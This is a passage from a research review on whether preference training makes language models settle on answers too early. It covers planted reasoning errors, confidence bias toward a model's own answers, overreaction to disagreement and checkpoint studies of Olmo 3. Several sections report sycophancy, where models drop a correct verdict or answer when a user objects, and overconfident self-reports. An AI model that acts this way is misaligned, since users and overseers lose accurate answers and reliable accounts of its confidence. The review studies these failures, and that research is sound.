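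These figures are only correlations. A hard problem makes both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong, and sorting the problems into three bands of difficulty removes only part of that effect. A wrong forced answer can also come from an unfinished calculation rather than a mistake.

Liao and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning. They took the summary a model had written after solving a problem, deleted the sentences that revealed the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain of thought. In a second version, they also changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the first version and 28.5% from the second. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

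The planted error clearly changed the outcome, but the comparison exaggerates the harm. The unaltered text contained most of a correct solution, so some of the gap comes from the help it gave the model. The altered text was also a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, unlike an ordinary first step. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens after either version, so it had not simply accepted the text it was given.

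A second test compared how models did when given a flawed first step and when given only the question. Liao and colleagues collected 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. They used only steps from which both that model and a 14-billion-parameter one had failed to recover. Although these steps were unusually misleading, most of the eight models tested lost only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, or roughly two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost no accuracy. Models also wrote more after a flawed step than when given only the question, so they were doing extra work to recover.

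Two of the models, Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS, are further-trained versions of a third. They solved more problems than the original when they started fresh, but a bad start lowered their scores by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original. Further training may have made them less able to recover, or they may have had more correct answers to lose.

### One question asked 210 times

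In Jo's experiment with the car-wash question, reasoning rarely led the model to the right answer. Jo ran Qwen3-8B 210 times, using five system prompts, with and without a chain of thought. The model recommended driving, the correct answer, 10 times and walking 194 times, so 95% of its clear recommendations were wrong. It gave no clear recommendation in the other 6 runs.

Longer thinking helped a little. Excluding ten runs that always took the most probable token, the model recommended walking in 95 of 100 runs without a chain of thought and 89 of 100 with one. Jo's first version of the experiment suggested a larger benefit, but many of those runs hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before reaching an answer. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens removed most of the apparent benefit.

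One prompt required a fixed answer format with a slot labelled "Action", and all 42 runs with it were wrong. Jo suggests that the slot locks the answer in. The evidence for this is weak. Another prompt combined the same format with a user profile, and its error rate with a chain of thought was 85%, the same as with no system prompt. Without a chain of thought, a prompt with the profile but not the format produced errors in every run, although the profile stated that the car was in the user's driveway.

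The 95% is an error rate, so it doesn't show when the model settled on walking. The model may have weighed distance, weather and effort, which all favour walking, and reached the wrong conclusion only at the end because it never considered the car. Jo tried to score whether the answer came before the reasoning, but dropped the scoring after it failed a validation check.

Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. Five of those 15 runs ended with the correct advice to drive, so the model may have leaned towards walking and then revised. But the sample is small, and the oracle is sensitive to wording. When a "walk" answer was already written, the oracle detected it in 11 of 16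 runs with one phrasing and in only 2 with another.

All 210 runs used the car wash question and one small model, Qwen3-8B, so they don't measure how often models fail in this way on other questions.

### The hypothesis lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a mathematical account of how a first guess could take over a chain of thought. In their hypothesis lock-in model, a language model first draws a hypothesis $h_0$ in response to a question $q$. It then writes each reasoning token $R_t$ in the light of the question, the hypothesis and the text so far:

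$$h_0\sim P(\cdot\mid q),\qquad R_t\sim P(\cdot\mid q,h_0,R_1,\dots,R_{t-1})$$

They assume that each new token is at least as likely as the one before to support $h_0$, since the supporting text keeps accumulating. They also assume that the model's stated confidence rises with the share of supporting tokens. But the answer's correctness depends only on $h_0$, which never changes, so more reasoning raises the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

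The lock-in comes entirely from the added assumption that later tokens increasingly support the first guess. The formula alone doesn't imply lock-in, because reasoning that depends on a hypothesis can still count against that hypothesis. For example, a mechanic who suspects a flat battery might test it because of that suspicion and find it fully charged.

We can test that assumption by comparing accuracy before and after reasoning. Let $g$ be the share of first guesses that are right, $c$ the chance that reasoning corrects a wrong guess, and $d$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Final accuracy is then

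$$A=g(1-d)+(1-g)c$$

Under complete lock-in, $c$ and $d$ are both zero and accuracy stays at $g$. If accuracy rises to $A$, the model must have corrected at least a share $(A-g)/(1-g)$ of its wrong guesses during reasoning.

Hiremath and Hiremath's own data fail this test. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, with prompts that asked for anything from no reasoning to a thorough solution with checks. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most reasoning. If the questions were comparable, reasoning corrected at least 52% of the wrong guesses. The comparison is rough, because only 42% of responses in the study were usable and the usable ones may differ between prompts. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis midway and that this partly explains the rise.

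Their evidence on confidence is harder to use. The gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 25 as reasoning increased, whereas lock-in predicts it should grow. They also report an expected calibration error of 4.4 points for the condition with the 49-point gap. By their formula, the calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The paper's main result, that calibration gets worse and then better with more reasoning, depends on the calibration errors.

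Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that RLHF strengthens lock-in because raters prefer confident, coherent answers. They did not compare models with and without RLHF, so this remains a conjecture.

### First guesses that reasoning overturns

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better data for the same test in *The First Impression Problem*. They had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning and took the most common answer as the first guess. The tasks were counting letters in a word, logic puzzles from the KnowLogic set, and AIME problems. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right with its first guess and after reasoning. The number in brackets is the minimum percentage of wrong first guesses that reasoning corrected, calculated with the formula above.

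| Model | Counting letters | Logic puzzles | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8 → 99.2 (98) | 29.4 → 54.0 (35) | 3.3 → 76.7 (76) |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8 → 92.6 (88) | 29.7 → 51.6 (31) | 0.0 → 73.3 (73) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3 → 73.3 (68) | 24.9 → 27.2 (3) | 0.0 → 63.3 (63) |

On the counting and mathematics tasks, these models corrected most of their wrong guesses. The smallest model came closest to lock-in on the logic puzzles, where reasoning barely raised its accuracy, but it may have replaced many wrong guesses with other wrong answers. A forced guess also may not be the answer the model would have held at the start of its normal reasoning. Still, the models corrected their first guesses too often for those guesses to constrain all later steps.

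### Excessive rechecking

In Dang and colleagues' study, first guesses still affected the reasoning, but they made it longer. The researchers split the questions into halves by how far the model's 64 guesses were from its final answer. The models wrote 21% to 43% more tokens on the half where the guesses were further away. For example, DeepSeek-R1 guessed that "strawberry" has two r's. It then counted letter by letter and got three, but wrote "Wait" and started checking again.

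Dang and colleagues found that the models needed about the same number of tokens to reach a first reasoned answer whether or not their guesses agreed with it. Most of the extra text came after that answer, which suggests that it wasn't mainly due to harder questions taking longer to solve.

Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to test whether the first guess itself causes the extra checking. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model's reasoning reached an answer. The remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 54%. Accuracy fell slightly on the counting tasks and rose on the harder ones. The researchers argue that rereading the question revives the first guess, and they found that the model's attention to the question rose more than fourfold just before it wrote a word like "wait". But deleting the question also leaves the model with less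 to check its work against, which could shorten the reasoning regardless of its first guess.

The second experiment changed the model's first guess directly. The researchers took letter-counting questions on which the model's guesses were close to its reasoned answers and trained the model on false statements about the answers. Compared with training on false statements about other questions, this made its reasoning 28% longer and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. They also trained the model on true statements about questions it had guessed poorly. Its reasoning became 31% shorter, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 76.6%. This is good evidence that a first guess can affect how long a model keeps checking, at least when counting letters.

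In rechecking of this kind, the model may keep checking a sound result only because the result conflicts with its first guess, so the rechecking isn't necessarily a sign of open-mindedness. It also doesn't fit a simple account in which models settle on an answer too soon and stop looking. In extreme cases, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B repeated the same text until it reached its length limit and never gave a final answer.

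Dang and colleagues suggest that outcome reinforcement learning may encourage repeated self-checking. They did not test this, but they tried DPO on the same model with data that favoured short solutions. On the counting task, DPO cut the average length of reasoning by about 37%, but the extra length on questions with poor guesses fell only from 294 tokens to 258. Preference training can therefore shorten a chain of thought without removing much of the first guess's influence. The training data came from a method for shortening reasoning, not from people's ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of raters' preferences.

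### The pull of a model's own answer

A model's answer stays in the text it reads before its next reply. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options as the answer, presented as coming from either the model or the user. Then they asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

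The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the model's probabilities, 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models had not necessarily chosen these answers, and an answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise their confidence in it.

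This comparison can't show whether a model favours its own answers or discounts the user's. But confidence was closer to actual accuracy when the answer appeared to come from the user, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model to rate its confidence.

The study also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised calibration error on MMLU by 13.1 points on average, while accuracy rose by 3.7 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of error. The effect of tuning ranged from about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. But instruction tuning here means all post-training, so the figures don't separate the effects of SFT and preference training. They also measure confidence in an immediate answer, with no chain of thought.

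Higher confidence matters more if it makes a model less willing to change its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured this willingness with questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two options. It then saw advice attributed to another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers invented the advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or contained no answer. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

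Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When it was given opposing advice, it changed its answer in 39.2% and 85.0% of cases, respectively. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, yet it raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer they could see.

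Kumaran and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- When they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the effect vanished. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the effect isn't ordinary anchoring on whatever answer appears first.
- When they asked which of two numbers was even and put the wrong answer in Gemma's earlier reply, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time. It was not simply copying its previous answer, and it could often reject an error that it could easily check.
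- When they invented cities and supplied all the latitudes in the prompt, the effect remained, so it doesn't depend on the model having to recall the facts.

Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that models favour options they have chosen. The bias grew when the prompt gave the model a sense of control over the choice, and it may be weaker in larger models.

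Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. If so, the higher ratings that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may reflect resistance to revision as well as poor calibration. But neither they nor Kumaran and colleagues tested whether preference training causes the effect.

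### Overreaction to other people's objections

The same experiment found that Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. If the observer has confidence $p$ in an answer and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other option, the observer's new confidence should be

$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

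For example, suppose the observer is 80% confident and the adviser, who is right 70% of the time, disagrees. Confidence should fall to 63%, and the observer should keep the answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. In the example, a shift that large would lower confidence to about 37% and reverse the decision. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

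Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%, even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time on a two-way choice. Such advice gives no information, so an ideal observer would ignore it. The threshold rose to 92% for advisers with 60% accuracy and 96% for those with 70% accuracy. The ideal thresholds are 60% and 70%, because an observer should switch only when the adviser is more reliable than the observer's own judgement.

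When Gemma could see its first answer, it still overreacted to disagreement by a factor of about two, but seeing the answer raised its confidence by more than enough to offset this. It ended up about 9 points overconfident, compared with 30 points underconfident when the answer was hidden. A model can therefore look reasonably balanced because two large errors nearly cancel.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may explain why models overreact to disagreement, because it can teach them to defer to other people's views. They don't offer it as the cause of the models' reluctance to change their answers, and they propose testing models trained without RLHF. Deference alone wouldn't fully explain the overreaction, since it would make models overreact to agreement too.

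Opposition doesn't always lower a model's confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models took part in 60 debates and privately rated their chances of winning after each of three rounds. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100%, but both sides tended to expect victory. The debaters had a side to defend, whereas Gemma was choosing a final answer and was allowed to change it.

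### Two kinds of revision

These results are a problem for the broad claim that preference training makes models resist revision. Gemma gave up answers for advice no better than a coin toss, and the reasoning models in Dang and colleagues' study kept checking answers they had already worked out.

A narrower version of the hypothesis could still be true, in which preference training makes a model less likely to correct itself in its own reasoning and more likely to give way when a user objects. Raters could reward both habits if they like answers that sound settled and replies that agree with them. Such a model might ignore a contradiction in its chain of thought, then apologise and change its answer when a user points it out.

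The studies here can't test this version because they measure the two kinds of revision in different models and tasks. Liao and colleagues planted errors in reasoning models' chains of thought, with no outside objection. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma gave fixed-format answers without written reasoning, and the objection came from outside. How readily a model revises its answers in a conversation is therefore poor evidence of how readily it does so while reasoning alone.

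New facts can also prompt revision, even when no one objects. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) gave eight models evidence about cyberattacks over several turns and asked after each turn who was responsible. The models rarely changed their first hypothesis, but the researchers had switched off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning.

A direct test would compare one model before and after preference training, giving it the same contrary fact under two conditions. In one, the fact would appear partway through the model's chain of thought, and in the other, a user would raise it after the answer. If preference training lowered the rate of correction in the first condition and raised it in the second, the narrower hypothesis would explain why the same model seems to resist correction while reasoning but is easily swayed in conversation. If both rates rose,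 training would have made the model more willing to revise, regardless of its effect on the confidence of the model's answers. The test would also need cases in which the objection is false, because a model that accepts every objection will abandon right answers as well as correct wrong ones.

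## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

The cleanest test of the hypothesis would compare two versions of a model that differ only in preference training. Some researchers approximate this by comparing finished models trained with different recipes. Others compare one model's checkpoints, which are the versions its developer saves after each training stage. These checkpoints share a base model and a size, which removes the largest differences between model families, but the training data changes between stages along with the method.

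### How often reasoning changes the first answer

Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to eight finished models: three instruction-tuned models, two reasoning models with further reinforcement learning, and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered once before writing any reasoning and once after. The distilled models changed their answers in 65% of cases, the instruction-tuned models in 25% and the reasoning models in 24%.

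Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models' lack of RLHF may matter, but these models' answers were also much less accurate before reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after reasoning for three models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | Instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | Reasoning (QwQ-32B) | Distilled (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
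| Law-school test, analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| Law-school test, reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

CommonsenseQA has five options, so the distilled model's initial score of 19% was no better than guessing. To reach 86%, it had to change at least 67% of its answers. On reading comprehension it scored 86% both times, so at least 72% of its answers were right both times and it changed at most 28%. The model had no RLHF in either case. Its first answers were much less accurate on CommonsenseQA, and that alone can produce a high rate of change.

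The instruction-tuned model with the same base scored 87% on CommonsenseQA without reasoning, so the distilled model probably guessed there because it had learned always to reason first. If so, it was not really revising a position when it later changed its first answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were at the start, on a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means it is spread evenly. On CommonsenseQA, the distilled models averaged 0.59, the instruction-tuned models 0.14 and the reasoning models 0.13. The distilled models were the most uncertain on every group of tests except StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the reasoning models averaged 0.72 and the distilled models 0.46. So models trained with RLHF don't always start out confident.

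How often a model changed its answer is also a poor guide to whether the changes were improvements. Across the nine tests, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of about half a point in the instruction-tuned models, 14 points in the reasoning models and 30 points in the distilled models. The instruction-tuned and reasoning models changed their answers about equally often, but the instruction-tuned models changed nearly as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

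Training data could also explain the distilled models' behaviour. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often models write "wait", which often comes before a recheck of a step. Per 100,000 tokens, the Qwen2.5-32B base model wrote it less than once and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote it 325 times. Imitating R1's reasoning was enough to add the word, whether or not RLHF would later have removed it.

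### Variety lost at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 varied across its training checkpoints. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, and averaged the distances between pairs. The table shows how much each training stage increased or reduced this variety, as a percentage of the base model's. RL-Zero is a set of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

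| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In the Think line, where little variety was left, DPO removed 4 of the remaining 38 points, or about a tenth. In the Instruct line it removed 23 of 62, or more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues think the starting point explains most of the difference. Once a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair both resemble that answer, and DPO has little to push apart. The data also differed, since the Instruct pairs included longer conversations and comparisons judged by a GPT model.

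The two lines are also less separate than they appear in the table. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after its SFT, and training on a broader mix of sources restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost during SFT. Whether SFT reduced or raised variety therefore depended on the data.

Outcome rewards can also reduce the variety of answers. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT. DPO had slightly increased variety on the same problems. RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but it solved only 50% to 61% of these problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

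Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

### Why variety is not commitment

Karouzos and colleagues deleted the chain of thought before measuring variety, so they measured only the variety of final answers. That variety can change independently of when each chain settles on an answer.

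Training could reduce the variety of a model's answers while delaying commitment. Suppose that before training, a model picks one of four options at random in its first line and then defends it. Sixteen samples will contain a wide mix of answers, although each one commits immediately. If the trained model instead works the problem out and reaches the right option in its last line every time, its samples will all give the same answer.

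Variety across samples can be measured by the entropy $H(A\mid x)$, the uncertainty about the final answer $A$ given only the question $x$. The uncertainty that remains partway through a chain is $H(A\mid x,R_t)$, where $R_t$ is the reasoning written so far. For the model that picks at random, the uncertainty is two bits before the first line and zero after it. For the careful model, it is zero from the start, because anyone who knows the model can predict that it will get the answer right. But forced answering at that point would show that the model hasn't yet worked the answer out.

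Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their reasoning. The answers became no more varied, so they conclude that training had already narrowed the range of answers. But accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, so the models could not produce many of the correct answers without reasoning. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, skipping the reasoning did not affect quality.

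### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured narrowing token by token, which comes closer to what happens inside a chain of thought. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

$$B=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $Y_{1:N}$ is an output of $N$ tokens and $H$ is its entropy, measured with natural logarithms. The branching factor is 2 if a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, and 1 if it has only one possible token at each step. Even at a branching factor of 1.2, a model has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely outputs of 100 tokens ($1.2^{100}$).

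Post-trained models, mostly from the Llama family, had branching factors two to five times lower than their base versions. The gap was largest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

The branching factor usually falls further as the output gets longer, which may look like growing commitment. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of the text with random tokens. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the output continued. Models therefore narrow their options as they write even without preference training, although post-trained models start with a lower branching factor.

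Much of the early drop may reflect phrasing rather than conclusions. In another experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of the text, but whenever it was unsure of the next word, the smaller post-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor sharply. A model that nearly always opens with "Sure" has a low branching factor at that point, but it hasn't necessarily chosen an answer.

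R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in both this study and Lewis-Lim and colleagues'. On science and mathematics questions, it had a branching factor of 1.23, compared with 1.31 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.35 for the base model, which makes it the most constrained of the three by this measure. Yet it belongs to the group of distilled models that changed their answers most often in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment. A chain of thought can be predictable word by word and still reach a different answer from the model's first guess.

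Yang and colleagues offer more direct evidence of commitment, but it is hard to interpret. They cut this model's outputs at the 25th and 200th tokens, sampled new endings, and found that accuracy dropped, especially after the later cut. They conclude that the model had committed to a path. However, if the sampling settings are the same, new endings should be right as often on average as the original ones, because both are drawn from the same distribution. The drop must therefore come from something else, such as how the openings were chosen or a change in sampling settings.

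The study also measured the effect of each training stage separately on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a third set of public checkpoints, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new comparisons of the model's latest outputs preserved more variety. Preference training usually narrows the output further, but its share of the total narrowing depends on how the model is trained.

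### Whether the written steps still matter

If preference training made models decide first and justify afterwards, their written steps should have less influence on what follows. Niall Dalton tested this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* by having the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct add numbers of two, four or six digits. Addition suits the question because the steps that matter, such as carrying a 1 to the next column, are known in advance.

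Dalton took the models' written solutions, blocked each model's attention to one step at a time, and measured how much its predictions for the later steps and the answer changed. Steps that applied a carry or split up a number had more influence after DPO than after SFT. Steps that restated the problem or formatted the text had little influence at any stage. If DPO had made the written reasoning irrelevant to the answer, we would expect the carrying and splitting steps to have lost influence.

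The greater influence didn't bring a matching gain in accuracy. Among problems that each model finished both with and without written reasoning, only the final checkpoint, after outcome reinforcement learning, gained significantly from the reasoning (6.2 percentage points). That gain was not significantly larger than the SFT model's. When Dalton gave each model the reasoning written by the others, all three answered more accurately with the final model's reasoning than with the SFT or DPO model's. So DPO seems to have made the model's written steps no more useful while making the model depend more on them, which can carry mistakes forward as well as correct results.

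The influence scores measure changes in probability, so a model with sharper predictions may score higher after the same disturbance. On subtraction problems, the DPO and final models scored higher than the SFT model across many kinds of step, and the difference was less specific to borrowing, the counterpart of carrying. Some of the increase may therefore be general.

Dalton also let the models write new continuations with steps hidden. Hiding the step that uses a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step, probably because the previous step usually states the carry as well. When Dalton hid both steps, the final model made significantly more errors than when a random pair was hidden. The SFT model showed a similar but uncertain effect. These results support the view that the models rely on the steps to reach their answers, at least in simple arithmetic, but they don't establish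 that DPO increased this reliance.

### Revision at each stage

If preference training weakens revision, signs of revision such as the word "wait" should become rarer at the DPO stage. Kou and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 wrote "wait" at different stages of training. The rate was 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining stage. It rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later part of pretraining whose data included reasoning traces, and was 4.8 at the end of SFT.

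The checkpoint after DPO had a rate of 3.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 4.5. The figures of 4.8 and 3.9 come from separate series of measurements, and Kou and colleagues compare rates only within a series because sampling settings affect them strongly. The drop therefore may not mean that DPO made the word slightly rarer. Even if it did, most of the habit remained.

Reinforcement learning had a larger effect when it started directly from the base model, raising the rate of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4. Kou and colleagues tested whether the word still signaled errors by inserting arithmetic mistakes into partial solutions. After a mistake, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 47.1% of cases for the base model and 73.7% for the trained model. After correct steps, the share rose from 19.9% to 25.4%. The trained model therefore responded to more errors but also raised more false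 alarms.

A model that rarely writes "wait" does not necessarily reason poorly. Eighteen other models went directly to outcome reinforcement learning from base models that did not use the word. After training, 17 of them still almost never used it, but the median accuracy gain across all 18 was 42.9 points. They may have revised their reasoning in other words, or solved the problems without needing to revise.

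Models' tendency to revise an answer after a user objects develops differently during training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In each trial, they gave the model a short account of someone's behaviour and a verdict, presented as the model's own, that the behaviour was wrong or acceptable. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more likely the model was to drop the verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

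Before any post-training, most models already gave way when users disagreed with them. In Olmo 3 7B, a user's disagreement made the model 24 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict at the end of the main pretraining stage, and 59 points more likely early in mid-training, when instruction data was added. Post-training then reduced this effect in the Instruct line and increased it in the Think line, each by about 15 points or less. Both lines include DPO, so a DPO stage doesn't consistently make models more or less likely to give way.

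These results are evidence against RLHF being the only source of the overreaction to disagreement that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma. Preference training seems to matter more for which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict the final model's pattern across questions. A score of 0 means no help beyond the checkpoint's behaviour without pressure, and 1 means a perfect prediction. In the Instruct line, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. In the Think line, the SFT checkpoint already scored 0.89, and DPO added only 0.02. As with variety, DPO changed more in the Instruct line.

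### What else changes between checkpoints

Even a clear change at Olmo's DPO stage could not show the effect of human preferences, because models supplied the preference pairs. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. If the small model tends to jump to conclusions, DPO on these pairs would discourage early commitment, whereas DPO on the choices of human raters who like quick conclusions could encourage it.

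The contrast within each pair matters as much as the preferred answer, so DPO can teach a model something it doesn't learn from the preferred answers alone. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on only the preferred answers, performance fell on every test. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak ones, improved performance in mathematics and programming.

When models are trained on different data, it is hard to attribute differences between them to the training method. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) reduced this problem in *Know When You're Wrong* by training one model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. SFT cut its calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 points. DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, made its confidence less reliable.

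SFT and DPO can produce different levels of confidence from identical data. Suppose a model can't distinguish between a group of questions, and the answer to 70% of them is "yes". SFT loss is lowest when the model assigns "yes" a probability of 70%, which is well calibrated. DPO instead amplifies the majority answer, just as it amplifies a mild preference among raters. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that began at 50% and reached DPO's exact solution would end at 99.98%.

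Xie and colleagues built their DPO pairs from correct and incorrect labels, so the model's overconfidence did not depend on raters preferring confident answers. GRPO had a similar effect without any preference pairs. The experiment is good evidence about training methods, but it measured confidence in answers rather than when the model settled on an answer in its chain of thought.

Reasoning can also cause miscalibration without post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so after a chain of thought. Their explanation is that next-token training calibrates a model only when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers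 before it starts writing. Comparing a base model that answers at once with a post-trained model that reasons would therefore mix the effects of training and reasoning.

Training can change how accurately a probe reads a model's activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, asked OLMo 2 7B to recall which of several labels belonged to a name. Its failures in 400 trials fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, and then to 49 after DPO. A probe's accuracy at reading the correct label from the model's activations also rose after SFT, from 78.7% to 95.3%. If researchers used probes to measure when a model commits to an answer, an answer that had only become easier to read could look like one that the model reached earlier.

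Reusing an old probe creates the opposite problem. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Researchers who compare checkpoints therefore need to retrain their probes and report each probe's accuracy at the end of the reasoning, when the answer is known.

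The order of the training stages also matters, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five routes: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The same design would suit a study of early commitment. Ettinger and colleagues have already trained some of the models it would need, running the same final reinforcement learning mix on Olmo 3 Think with and without the DPO stage, but they compared the results on performance. Using forced answering on both versions with the same questions would show whether the DPO stage makes the finished model settle on an answer earlier. Researchers would need a third version, trained on preference pairs from people, to test the effect of raters' taste as well.

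## Tests where evidence is missing or arrives gradually

A model that settles on an answer early may already know it, and comparing checkpoints can't rule that out. Some researchers therefore withhold information the model needs, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question or a patient's test results. Any firm answer is then premature, however the model reached it. Doctors can make the same mistake, called premature closure, by settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to support it.

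### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions and mixed these with the intact ones. They told the models to select the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. When no option was correct, the models still chose one 55% to 81% of the time on MedQA and 53% to 82% on AfriMed-QA.

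Handler and colleagues then added a safety rule requiring the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. They also ran open-ended tests with a different rule, requiring the models to express uncertainty rather than speculate and to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies. The table shows the percentage of cases that counted as premature closure, without and with the safety rule.

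| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, no correct option | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
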